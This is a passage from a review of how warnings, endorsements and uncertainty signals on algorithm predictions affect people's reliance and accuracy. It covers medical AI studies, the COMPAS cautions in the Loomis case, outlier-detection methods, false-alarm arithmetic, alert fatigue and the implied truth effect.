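*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial with a similar task, also measured accuracy. Pharmacists checked whether a medication was the right one. They made the correct decision 91.3% of the time without help, 93.1% with an AI that showed its uncertainty and 94.2% with an AI that gave only its answer. The AI that showed its uncertainty increased trust, but pharmacists were slightly more accurate overall with the one that didn't.

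The overall figures combine two kinds of decision, which the uncertainty display affected differently. When the AI correctly advised rejecting a wrong drug, pharmacists rejected it 96.1% of the time with the display and 91.8% of the time without it. When the AI correctly advised approving the right drug, they did better without the display. Seeing the uncertainty may have made pharmacists more cautious about approving any drug. Approving a wrong drug can injure a patient, while rejecting a correct one may only cause a delay, so a pharmacy might prefer the display even if it lowers the overall percentage of correct decisions.

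### Distrust without a better answer

Confidence scores, an alternative to alerts on selected cases, can also change doctors' behaviour without improving their diagnoses. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a breast cancer aid on 28 healthcare professionals. High scores raised trust but led people to rely on the AI too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer, which is consistent with caution but useful only if it leads to a better diagnosis.

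In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's labels for blood cell images with an uncertainty score beside each label. They agreed with the wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong labels had high uncertainty scores, but others had low scores, which gave the experts a false reason to trust those labels. The experts always saw the score before they answered, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted more mistakes without it.

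*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on doctors and AI, reports some more encouraging results. In 11 of the 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Signals of confidence, good explanations and feedback on how the system had performed were among the factors that influenced this. The 11 studies reported benefits such as more accurate diagnoses, but three also found that people sometimes relied on the AI too much or used it to confirm what they already believed.

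Doctors may be unable to correct the AI even if they trust it less in the right cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Some of the AI's risk estimates fitted the case and others conflicted with it. No alert marked the conflicting estimates, but the residents' median confidence was 2 for those estimates and 4 for the ones that fitted. The residents still recommended the right next step in only 67.3% of cases with a conflicting estimate, compared with 84.0% of the other cases.

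Nearly all of this drop came from the early-stage residents. Advanced residents were right 90.7% of the time with a fitting estimate and 89.3% with a conflicting one. Judging from the percentages, the two groups were probably the same size, in which case early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. Many of them probably doubted the estimate but didn't know what to recommend instead.

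These residents already suspected what they would have learned from an alert. They needed a second opinion, more information about the patient or better training in reading the images. The same may be true of the non-radiologists who wanted so many warnings about chest X-rays. They depend on the AI more than radiologists do, so they have more reason to want to know when it is unreliable, but they may also find it harder to come up with a better answer.

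## Can a general warning or training replace a signal on each case?

To put a signal on each case, a developer has to build something that recognises unusual cases. It would be easier to warn people once that the algorithm makes mistakes, or to give them a short lesson before they start. Experiments on these approaches give little reason to expect the same benefit. People who know that an algorithm sometimes makes mistakes still have to work out which cases it gets wrong.

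### A warning that shifts every adjustment

The invented sales algorithm illustrates the difference. Its forecasts are 10 units too high on inliers, which make up four cases in five, and 50 units too high on outliers. Suppose a person who subtracts 20 from every forecast reads a notice that the forecasts are often too high, and starts subtracting 25.

| What the person learns | Subtracted on inliers | Subtracted on outliers | Average deviation |
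|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| The forecasts are often too high | 25 | 25 | 17.0 |
| The forecasts are usually good | 15 | 15 | 11.0 |
| The best single amount to subtract | 10 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Which cases are inliers and which are outliers | 15 | 34 | 7.2 |

The notice is true, but it makes this person's predictions worse because they were already subtracting too much in most cases. Someone who subtracts only 5 would benefit from the same increase, since going from 5 to 10 lowers the average deviation from 13 to 8. For both people, the two adjustments stay equal, so the average deviation can't fall below 8.

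A general warning can do more for people who make their own estimate in each case. Suppose a warning lowers the weight someone gives a pricing model from 0.6 to 0.4. On an ordinary flat, where their own estimate is $50,000 below the model's, their adjustment to the model's price grows from $20,000 to $30,000. On the 726-square-foot flat with three bathrooms, which they would value at $800,000, it grows from about $286,000 to $430,000. The warning widens the gap between the two adjustments only because this person already had a better idea of what the odd flat was worth.

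### Five cautions for Wisconsin's judges

Courts in Wisconsin use a general warning of this kind. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty there to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen his risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Loomis argued that the use of a secret formula violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) disagreed, but it required five written cautions in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score:

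| Caution | Defendants it applies to |
|---|---|
| The company keeps the way it calculates the scores secret | All |
| The scores rely on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual | All |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk | Minority offenders |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin | All |
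| The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | All |

The caution about the national sample resembles an outlier warning, but it applies to every defendant in the state. Only the caution about minority offenders gives a judge a reason to treat one defendant's score differently from another's. It also suggests that minority offenders' scores may be too high, but not by how much.

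The court wanted the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), objected that scepticism alone does little to help judges decide how far to discount a score. Most judges can't work this out themselves, because the formula is secret and few studies have tested it.

The court's opinion quotes guidance that corrections staff should be expected to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not account for. Since every report carries the same cautions, a judge can't use them to identify which ten or so reports in a hundred those are.

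*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises the court in the Loomis case for relying on judges' discretion to solve the problem. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But scores can improve sentencing only if they influence some decisions, and judges then need a way to tell which decisions the scores should influence.

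### What the cautions did to people's judgements

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021), Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings on 878 American lay people with jury experience. The participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

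A uniform shift would produce this pattern. If a person lowers every risk estimate by five percentage points, the decision changes only for defendants close to that person's threshold for bail. The defendants' ranking by estimated risk stays the same, so the person is no better at telling future reoffenders from the rest.

The researchers also tried stronger warnings, which used plain language and told people how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. The results were essentially the same. The warnings also did not change bail decisions when people saw the prediction without first deciding on their own, or when the sample included more defendants who had committed violent crimes.

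Only feedback had some effect. When participants also had an incentive to find the right answer, the effect was small and weakly significant. Adding strong graphical warnings made it clearly significant, and people then followed the machine's advice less, but they did so when the advice was closer to the truth. This is worse than if they had trusted every prediction a little less, which would have moved them away from good and bad advice alike.

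When most of the advice is right, people who distrust all of it equally will tend to reject more correct advice than wrong advice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi report an earlier bail experiment in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, in which COMPAS was right in slightly more than 65% of cases. Someone who rejects its predictions at random will therefore reject a correct one nearly twice as often as a wrong one.

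Judges might respond differently from lay people, and the experiment was about bail, while the court's ruling concerned sentencing. The court also wanted to make judges aware of the due process problems, and the cautions might do that without making anyone more accurate. The experiment is still good evidence that general cautions do little for accuracy, since so many variations on them failed. But no group received signals on individual cases, so the experiment can't show how much better those would have worked with the same people judging the same defendants.

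### Looking for an AI's errors before using it

Practice might work better than a written warning, because people can see the AI's mistakes for themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with ten words highlighted as its explanation, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the AI was correct on eight in each set.

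The researchers called the training debugging. Participants looked at eight more reviews, corrected highlights that seemed wrong and decided whether the AI's answer was right. After each review they learned whether it was, and which highlights they had missed. He and colleagues expected this to make people better at judging when to rely on the AI, but it did not:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
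|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Participants did slightly worse on both of the last two measures, although the fall on the last one could easily be due to chance. They would have improved on both if they had learned to spot the AI's errors, whereas suspicion alone would have made them switch less often when the AI was right and keep their own correct answers more often.

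The training may not have caused the decline. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the trained groups. The session also took 51 minutes on average, instead of the 30 the researchers had expected, so people may have been tired by the end. The experiment shows no benefit from the training and provides only weak evidence of harm.

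This lesson might fail for two reasons. Participants already trusted the AI too little, so more practice at finding its faults was the wrong remedy. They thought it had been right about 5.8 times out of ten, when the true figure was eight. The lesson also misrepresented the AI's accuracy, which He and colleagues deliberately set to 50% during the training. They wanted to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how well the AI performed.

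The training may also have contained no pattern to learn, because the researchers chose at random whether the AI's advice was correct on each review. Participants could learn that the AI makes mistakes, but perhaps not what kind of review leads to one. An algorithm's errors on outliers do have a pattern, so training about them would give people something to learn.

The order of the examples may matter too. One group first saw examples where both the AI's answer and its explanation were poor. In cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, these people switched to its answer 43% of the time before the training and 29% afterwards. He and colleagues warn that a bad first impression can lead people to underuse a good system. But the differences between the orders were not statistically significant, so avoiding a bad first impression is a reasonable precaution, though the effect is not established.

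People's opinion of themselves also affects how they use advice. In the dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, He (2025) concludes that mistaken views of the AI's competence can cause over-reliance, and mistaken views of one's own can cause under-reliance. A lesson that covers only the AI's faults doesn't address people's mistaken views of their own competence.

### What a lesson would have to teach

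*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied a broader kind of instruction, which teaches people about machine learning itself. Evidence from schools on such lessons is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint, co-written by Aru, which found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Both results can be right, because a student may use a chatbot more thoughtfully and still fail to notice a wrong answer.

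To replace signals, a lesson would have to enable people to sort the cases themselves. Suppose a person learns how large the sales algorithm's errors are on each kind of case. They recognise a share *r* of the outliers, but also mistake a share *s* of the inliers for outliers. Each mistake of either kind puts them 40 units off, so their average deviation is

0.8 × 40 × *s* + 0.2 × 40 × (1 − *r*) = 32*s* + 8(1 − *r*)

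This is below 8, the best result without any sorting, only if *s* is less than a quarter of *r*. A person who recognises 60% of the outliers must therefore mistake fewer than 15% of the inliers for outliers. Because inliers are so much more common, a lesson that leads people to treat most cases as outliers does more harm than good.

A general warning or training can work when outliers are easy to recognise. A shop manager who knows that the algorithm learned from days between 10°C and 30°C can check whether today's temperature is outside that range. People could also apply a rule such as "Be careful when a flat has more bathrooms than bedrooms" without a signal on each case. But a person can't remember a rule for every odd combination of eight features, let alone a hundred. Nobody can write a rule for a weakness they haven't found yet, though software that compares each case with the training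 data may still flag the cases it affects.

Specific rules of this kind are still more useful than an overall accuracy figure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that an everyday user may not know how to interpret a score of 85% on a standard test. It suggests instead giving people reports on how a model is likely to behave, to correct their mistaken guesses about where it will do well.

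### Does the lesson last when the signals stop?

Signals on individual cases might, with repeated use, teach people to tell unusual cases from ordinary ones without help. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call their signals an educational intervention. No published study seems to have tested whether people learn this by removing the signals after a period of use.

The closest design is in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also used hotel reviews. Participants studied guidelines drawn from a model, examples, or both, and then judged reviews without the model's help. The researchers compared them with people who had no training. This design can show whether people retain what they learn from a model about fake reviews, but not whether they remember where the model goes wrong, because they had no model predictions to correct.

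A simple, direct test would have one group work through fifty cases with signals and then fifty without, while another group had no signals at all. The test would measure the difference between each person's adjustments on outliers and on inliers. In the earlier illustration, a person with both signals subtracted 19 units more on outliers than on inliers. If the difference stayed near 19 after the signals stopped, the person would have learned to recognise outliers. If it fell to the other group's level, the signals would have marked outliers without teaching people to recognise them. It could fall below that level if people had stopped looking for unusual features because they relied on the signals.

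Training can go out of date even when people remember it. If a developer retrains the sales algorithm on data from a heatwave, a day at 42°C may no longer be an outlier, and a manager who remembers the old warnings will change good forecasts. The developer can update a signal along with the algorithm, but has to teach people again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court foresaw a similar problem and wanted its cautions updated as new evidence came in, such as a Wisconsin validation study.

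### Telling people what a signal means

General instruction is more promising as an addition to signals than as a replacement for them. One doctor interviewed by Radensky and colleagues took an alert about a misplaced heat map as a sign of a brilliant conclusion. A sentence of explanation beforehand might have prevented that. People can also learn from instructions what a missing signal means, and that an endorsement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

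From instruction, people can also learn the size and direction of the usual error, which a signal alone doesn't include. In the sales example, someone can get every forecast right by using both signals together with these figures, but not by using only the signals or only the figures.

Real errors vary much more from case to case, and an organisation may have few past outliers for calculating an average error. If errors on outliers go in both directions, the average may be close to zero, leaving people nothing to subtract. The instruction can then only cover what to do after a warning, such as looking up the original records or asking a colleague for a separate estimate.

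## What happens when signals are wrong or too frequent?

The signals in *Warnings and Endorsements* were correct by design. In practice, software has to decide which cases are unusual, and it will sometimes flag ordinary cases and miss unusual ones. Because unusual cases are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Users therefore have to decide how much to trust a warning, and how much to trust a prediction that comes without one.

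### How software finds unusual cases

The simplest method is a range check, which flags any case with a feature value below the lowest or above the highest in the training data. If an algorithm learned from days between 10°C and 30°C, the check flags a day at 42°C and can give the temperature as the reason. But a single outlier in the training data can make the check miss unusual cases. If the data include one day at 45°C, a day at 42°C passes, although the algorithm has learned almost nothing about such heat.

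A developer can tighten the limits to leave out the most extreme 1% of values on each feature. This causes trouble when there are many features. With 100 unrelated features, 63% of ordinary cases would break at least one limit:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A range check also ignores combinations, so it would pass the flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. *Mahalanobis distance* takes combinations into account:

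*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of a case's feature values, *μ* is the list of averages in the training data, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features, let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the number of standard deviations each value lies from its average, and let *r* be the correlation between the features. The formula then becomes

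*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

Suppose flats in the training data average two bedrooms and two bathrooms, with a standard deviation of one for each and a correlation of 0.8 between them. A flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms is then only one standard deviation from the average on each feature.

| Flat | *z*₁ (bedrooms) | *z*₂ (bathrooms) | *D*² | Flats at least this unusual |
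|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bedrooms, three bathrooms | +1 | +1 | 1.1 | 57% |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms | −1 | +1 | 10 | 0.7% |

The percentages are exact only if the features follow a bell curve, and room counts do so only roughly. Flats with many bathrooms usually have many bedrooms too, and the second flat stands out because it breaks this pattern. Without that correlation, both flats would be equally far from the average.

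Mahalanobis distance works poorly when the training data form separate groups. If an algorithm was trained only on studios and large family homes, a medium-sized flat could be close to the overall average and get a very low score, even though the training data included nothing like it.

Neither method suits raw images, because the brightness of a single pixel means little. Developers can instead measure distance in a neural network's internal features, the numbers it computes between receiving an image and giving its answer.

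### A detector tested without its users

*PolypSAM-Open* (Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to colonoscopy, using a system that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel). A standard version of the model often outlined surgical instruments as if they were polyps, and a doctor would have seen a neat outline with no sign of an error.

The researchers added a component that condenses each image into 64 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. They trained the system on 85% polyp images and 15% random noise. The training pulled the points for polyp images towards a common centre and pushed the points for noise away from it. The system scores a new image by its distance from the centre:

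*S*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *p*‖

Here *z* is the image's point and *p* is the centre. Polyp images were 0.02 from the centre on average, and images of instruments were 0.17 from it, although the system had seen no instruments in training. In a random pair of one instrument image and one polyp image, the instrument image had the higher score about 95% of the time. With two common scores based on the model's confidence in its outline, the figures were only 51% and 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Hasan and colleagues explain that instruments have sharp edges, which the model outlines with high confidence.

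These results are good evidence that the detector can recognise instruments in still images. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the flag helps doctors. A doctor can usually recognise a metal snare without help, so the flag might add little, and it could distract a doctor who is steering the camera. The system judges each image separately, so the flag may flicker on and off as an instrument enters the view. At the system's full speed of about six images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce roughly 18 false flags a minute. That speed is too slow for live video, which runs at 25 to 30 images a second, so the researchers intend the system for moments when the doctor holds the camera on one spot.

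They also tested only one kind of outlier. Blood, smoke, stool and motion blur can all make an image unusual, and the detector may handle them less well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) proposes tools for flagging atypical patients, but these too could find unusual cases without helping people with them.

### Why most warnings can be false alarms

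Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are outliers, and a detector flags 90% of the outliers (its hit rate) and 10% of the inliers (its false-alarm rate).

| | Outliers | Inliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or 32%, are correct. The detector is right about 90% of each kind of case, but there are 19 times as many inliers to be wrong about. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the share of outliers, then

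Share of warnings that are correct = *hπ* ÷ [*hπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

A detector that is right in 90% of its warnings when half of all cases are outliers would be right in only 8% if one case in a hundred were an outlier. Researchers often test detectors on data with far more outliers than users will see. Hasan and colleagues tested theirs on 590 images of instruments, which were the outliers, and 120 images of polyps, and they point out that this imbalance inflates the share of warnings that are correct. In their test, 99% of warnings were correct at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If instruments appeared in 5% of images, about 45% would be correct.

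### When a warning is worth giving

Let *G* be the average gain when the detector correctly flags an outlier, and *L* the average loss when it flags an inlier. For the flagged cases as a whole, warnings pay if

*hπG* > *f*(1 − *π*)*L*

In the example this means 45*G* > 95*L*, so a correct warning must help at least 2.1 times as much as a false one hurts.

The hypothetical sales algorithm shows how hard this can be. Its forecasts are 10 units too high on inliers and 50 too high on outliers. A person without signals subtracts 20 from every forecast. Suppose, as before, that with warnings this person subtracts 32 from flagged forecasts and 17 from the rest.

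| Cases | Number | Deviation without warnings | Deviation with warnings | Change in total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers with a warning | 45 | 30 | 18 | −540 |
| Inliers with a warning | 95 | 10 | 22 | +1,140 |
| Inliers without a warning | 855 | 10 | 7 | −2,565 |
| Outliers without a warning | 5 | 30 | 33 | +15 |

On the flagged cases, the warnings do more harm than good, but total deviation still falls by 18%, from 11,000 to 9,050 units, because the person adjusts less when there is no warning. If the person kept subtracting 20 from the unflagged forecasts, the detector would make their work worse overall.

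This person would do better without the detector. Subtracting 17 from every forecast would give a total deviation of 8,300. The warnings would help only if more than half were correct, because in this example a warning moves the person 12 units closer to the best prediction on an outlier and 12 units further from it on an inlier.

A developer can make more of the warnings correct by raising the threshold for a flag. Hasan and colleagues report how their detector performs at several thresholds. Applied to 1,000 images of which 50 show instruments, their rates would give these results:

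| False-alarm rate | Instruments flagged | Instruments missed | False alarms | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 8 | 95 | 31% |
| 5% | 39 | 11 | 48 | 45% |
| 1.7% | 34 | 16 | 16 | 68% |

The strictest threshold produces eight fewer correct flags than the loosest, but also 79 fewer false alarms. If a correct flag helped as much as a false alarm hurt, only the strictest threshold would do more good than harm. If missing an instrument were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the middle threshold would be best, and if it were twenty times as bad, the loosest would be. The false-alarm rates are uncertain, though, because 1.7% of 120 polyp images is only two images.

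What people do after a warning matters as much as the threshold. If a person checks the original records for each flagged case before deciding whether to change the forecast, a false alarm wastes only time. At five minutes per check, 140 warnings take 700 minutes, or about 16 minutes for each outlier found. That could be worthwhile for loan applications but not for umbrella orders.

A warning may also be true and still not worth giving, because unusual cases don't always involve a mistake. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) studied this with records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. The software looked for unusual treatment decisions, such as not ordering a blood test that doctors would normally order for a patient in that condition. Fifteen physicians assessed 222 of its alerts, with three physicians assigned to each, and at least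 two of the three found the alert useful in 121 cases. The useful share rose with the alert's score, which measured how unusual the decision was, from 19% among low scores to 72% among high scores. Still, many of the alerts were about decisions that the physicians saw no reason to question.

### When an endorsement is worth giving

For endorsements, the costly mistake is to endorse an outlier. Suppose that the detector endorses all 860 cases it doesn't flag. If a correct endorsement brings a gain *g* and a wrong one a loss *l*, endorsements pay on those cases when

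(1 − *f*)(1 − *π*)*g* > (1 − *h*)*πl*

For endorsements to help overall in the example, 855*g* must exceed 5*l*, which means a wrong endorsement must do less than 171 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Endorsements pass this test easily in the sales example. With the earlier adjustments of 16 for endorsed forecasts and 24 for the rest, endorsements reduce total deviation by 29%, while warnings from the same detector reduce it by 18%.

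Endorsements are much harder to justify when errors are dangerous. If each correct endorsement saves a doctor one minute, the 855 correct ones save 855 minutes. The endorsements are then worth having only if the five wrong ones do less harm on average than losing 171 minutes of a doctor's time, and a missed tumour would do far more.

People would also find it hard to learn that endorsements can be wrong. Only one endorsement in 172 is on an outlier, so a person might see hundreds of correct ones before a wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues found that people make less effort when an AI prediction is confident, so they may be least likely to notice a problem when the prediction has been wrongly endorsed. The calculation also leaves out inliers that the algorithm gets wrong, which even a perfect detector of unusual features would endorse.

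### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish *compliance*, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to trust that all is well when no alarm sounds, a narrower meaning than the word has in research on algorithms. Someone can show a lot of one and little of the other, for example by ignoring most smoke alarms but never checking the kitchen while the alarm is silent.

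Two detectors with the same overall accuracy can deserve different amounts of trust. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) describes an experiment in which people looked for mines with the help of an automated detector. The detector had two settings, both correct in 83 of 100 trials. Half of the trials contained a mine.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
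| False alarms in 50 trials without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 trials with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Alarms that are correct | 87% | 79% |
| Silences that are correct | 80% | 88% |

When there are fewer false alarms, people have more reason to act on an alarm but less reason to trust silence. They can't work this out from an accuracy figure of 83%, so they need to know the rates of false alarms and misses, as well as how common mines are. If 5% of trials contained a mine, about 25% of alarms would be correct on the first setting and 16% on the second.

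False alarms can make people respond less to later alarms, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites repeated findings of this effect, but also describes driving-simulator studies in which people braked sooner with warnings than without them, even with more than 20% false alarms. Both findings can be true because people may respond less often than they would to a perfect alarm but still do better than they would with none, especially when a false alarm only makes them glance at the road.

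A wrong signal may do less harm if it is a general prompt to look harder than if it directs people to a specific place or answer. In their first experiment, Song and Wolfe showed 46 young drivers short dashcam videos and asked them whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Three beeps sped up their answers even when the beeps were mistimed. On average, drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began when the beeps came half a second early, compared with 289 milliseconds when they came just as the hazard began. Accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, although the earliest beeps lowered it by about three percentage points. In earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, visual cues that pointed to a location also made people faster, but accuracy dropped drastically when the cue pointed to the wrong place.

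*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) explains that a danger may disappear after an early alert, which makes the alert a false alarm and can damage trust in the next one. A warning that a case is unusual has a similar problem if the algorithm's prediction turns out to be right. The person may remember the warning as a false alarm, even though it was correct that the case was unusual.

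People can also comply too little with a good alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reports that people working with an alarm system were often worse than the system alone at telling dangerous situations from safe ones. Most studies found that they relied too much on their own judgement.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospital software has warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses for decades, so it offers the best evidence on *alert fatigue*, which sets in when warnings become routine. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) traces the term to alarm fatigue in aviation and the nuclear industry. The hospital alerts concern prescriptions rather than an algorithm's predictions, but doctors must also choose whether to act on a warning or click past it.

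Doctors override most medication alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in an academic emergency department overrode 65,616 of 102,887 medication alerts, or 64%. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. For drug interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives override rates of 49% to 96% across healthcare systems.

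Users may override most warnings because most are wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. If 32% of warnings are correct, as in the example above, a perfect user would override the other 68%. The 2025 review also describes a medical centre where doctors and other staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant. Only about four mattered, so ignoring most of them was reasonable. But people may stop reading the alerts and override those four as well. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit.

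The medical centre later withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. Even if the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, only about four of the remaining twelve would matter.

Overrides can also show that doctors are still reading the alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors accepted it 1,479 times out of 2,361, or 63%, and the override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already taken such painkillers, but only 4% of those for other patients. They probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again. Whether or not that was medically sound, doctors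 who had stopped reading the alert would not have treated the two groups so differently.

There was a similar but smaller difference in the emergency department, where doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. They may have read alerts more carefully when the stakes were higher, or the sickest patients may have had more alerts that mattered.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or they may become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. Overloaded people need fewer alerts of any kind, while people who have grown used to one message might respond better if it appeared less often or named something specific about the case.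 The risk of desensitisation is particularly high for an outlier warning that always uses the same wording.

Evidence on how many alerts people can handle is weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time, and the study relied partly on their own reports, so it can't establish a safe limit.

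### What people infer from a missing warning

A missing warning can act as an endorsement even if nobody intended it to. An on-road study that Song and Wolfe cite found that drivers with collision warnings react faster when they get too close to the car in front, but also tend to follow more closely. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people searched for tumours in images that a computer had marked. They missed far fewer tumours when the mark was in the right place, but the results indicated that they relied on the marks too much. Someone who expects the computer to mark every tumour has less reason to search the rest of the image.

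Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, measured this inference with news headlines. In their first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels. For the other, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Headlines | No labels in the set | Some labels in the set |
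|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | | 0.187 |
| False, without a label | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a label | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The labels made people believe the marked headlines less and the unmarked ones slightly more. The increase, which the researchers call the *implied truth effect*, was about a third as large as the decrease.

A second study asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers put a large red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and explained what it meant. In a third group, they also put a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines.

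| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both kinds of stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | | | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

People who saw only "FALSE" stamps became more willing to share the false headlines that fact-checkers had missed. This effect disappeared and even reversed among people who saw both "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps. Afterwards, 38% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps thought that fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, compared with 16% of the group that saw both.

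Readers who draw this inference aren't necessarily being foolish. Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a person who updates beliefs correctly should trust unmarked headlines more. In the second study, half of the headlines were true and fact-checkers had covered 75% of them. For a headline without a "FALSE" stamp,

Probability of being true = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

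So it was reasonable to trust unmarked headlines more than before, when the probability was 0.5. The harm falls on the false ones that remain. Whether it outweighs the benefit depends on how many false headlines get a stamp. If a share *s* of them does, the second study's figures imply that sharing of false headlines falls overall only when

13.7*s* > 6.4(1 − *s*), so *s* > 0.32

The same calculation for the first study gives about 0.21. Fact-checkers who label only one false story in ten could therefore increase belief in false news. However, Pennycook and colleagues note that readers might infer less from a missing label if they knew how few stories anyone checks.

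Inferring that an unmarked case is ordinary is safer when the detector examines every case. In the example with 1,000 cases, a missing warning lowers the probability of an outlier from 5% to 0.6%, so people are right to worry a little less. Participants in *Warnings and Endorsements* would have benefited from this inference but seem to have drawn it only partly. But if the detector found just one outlier in ten and raised no false alarms, 45 of the 995 unmarked cases would still be outliers. The probability would fall only from 5% to 4.5%, and a person who was much reassured by a missing warning would be worse off.

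The remedy of marking both true and false headlines doesn't fully transfer either. The fact-checkers in the experiment never stamped a false headline "TRUE", so the false stories they missed stayed unmarked. A detector that endorses everything it doesn't flag would endorse each outlier it missed. To copy the experiment, it would need to leave doubtful cases unmarked.

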